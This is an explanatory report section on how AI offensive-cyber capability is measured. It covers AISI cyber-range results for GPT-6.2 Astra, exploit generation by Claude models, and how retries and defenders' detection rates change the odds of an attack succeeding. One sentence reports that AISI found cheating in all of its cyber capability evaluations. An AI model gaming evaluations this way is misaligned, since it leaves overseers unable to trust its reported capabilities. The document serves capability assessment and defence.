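AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must get through from start to finish. Measured progress on these also depends on the unit. In a study of seven models, AISI reports that the best run on one range completed 22 of 32 steps (69%), but those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need (43%). AISI has since raised its estimate of the expert time for that range to roughly 20 hours, a change equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

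By December 2026, evaluators were testing models on harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A ratio of success rates is useless here because the denominator is zero. Months ahead of trend can't be calculated either, because a single range that models either fail or solve has no trend line. The plain counts are more informative. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's record as 12 out of 12, which puts its success rate on this range above 78% with 95% confidence.

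The result shows what the model could do under test conditions. The developers' cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and Thesis9 mentions a setup error that gave the model a head start.

### When one success in a hundred is enough

Most of these measurements describe what a model can do half the time or 80% of the time. For some kinds of harm, a far lower success rate may be enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It takes about 69 attempts for an even chance and about 229 for a 90% chance.

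Attempts can be cheap. Thesis9 reports an estimated cost of $50 for GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on the Zero Energy range, and a hundred runs at that price would cost $5,000. Low success rates are also easy to overlook. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, a rate that would round to zero in an average score.

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised may need to know its 99% horizon. The 1% horizon is more relevant to someone who needs only one success and can tolerate a hundred failures. The curves used earlier to estimate 99% horizons also give the 1% horizon. The table shows how far apart the two are, and how long any horizon, such as the 80% horizon, would take to grow by that much if it doubled every 4.7 months.

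| Curve | 99% horizon, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | 1% horizon, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Doublings between them | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1/69 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 3.5 years |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 1/1,160 | 23 | 14.7 | 5.8 years |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 1/200 | 200 | 15.3 | 6 years |

On these curves, a model could become dangerous for a task of a given length several years before it became reliable enough to do that task unsupervised. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have a 1% horizon of 13 hours under a constant hazard and about 400 hours on the log-logistic curve. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the curves were fitted to software tasks and nobody has tested them at either extreme. But the 1% horizon is longer than the 99% horizon on any curve where success falls with task length, and the gap is large on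 all three of these curves.

The argument is weaker when attempts are not independent. If a model averages 1% because it always succeeds against one target in a hundred and never against the rest, repeating the attempt on a single target leaves the chance at 1%. If half of the targets are impossible and the model has a 2% chance per attempt on each of the others, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts on a target succeeds is 43%. Repeated runs on METR's tasks were far from independent.

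Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its Firefox tests, where nearly every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, even when the runs started from different places. Fixing those two flaws would have stopped most of the successes, however many times the model tried.

Defenders may also notice failures. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops the rest. The chance of ever succeeding is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or 17%. If each failure has a 20% chance of alerting someone, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 5%. Tests on undefended networks can't measure the detection rate, although the danger depends on it as much as on the success rate. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

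Retries matter most when a failed attempt wastes little time or money and success is easy to recognise. Software often meets both conditions. Biological work usually doesn't, and Anthropic describes it as full of bottlenecks and prone to failure. If one attempt took a month, a hundred in a row would take more than eight years. A 1% success rate could therefore be tolerable for a biological task but alarming for a cyber one.

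The 1% horizon also matters to defenders, because a company searching its own code for flaws can run a model a hundred times and keep the one useful result. Epoch AI notes that many defenders can search in parallel. Whether they benefit as much as attackers depends partly on how quickly they fix the flaws they find.

The number of attempts also affects published scores. Some benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index report the average result of a single attempt, while others count a task as solved if any of 8 or 16 attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a score of 50% over 16 attempts corresponds to a 4.2% success rate per attempt. Two models with the same reported score can therefore differ twelvefold in how often a single attempt succeeds. Cheating can also distort scores, and AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A threshold stated as a success rate needs to specify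 how many attempts the model gets, how much each may cost and who checks that the successes are real.
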